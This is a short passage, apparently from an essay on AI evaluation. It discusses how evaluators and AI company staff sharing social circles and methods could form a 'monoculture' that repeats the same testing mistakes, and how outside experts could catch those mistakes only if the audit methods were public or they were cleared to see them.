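The specialists' similarity to one another is a harder problem to fix. Kalkar and colleagues cite a warning that evaluators and AI company staff share social circles and schools of thought, which could create a "monoculture". If all five organisations in the example trust a certain kind of test that is unreliable, whichever one is drawn will make the same mistake. A statistician or a biologist from outside that circle might notice the mistake, but only if the auditor's methods and evidence are public or someone has cleared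 that outsider to see them.
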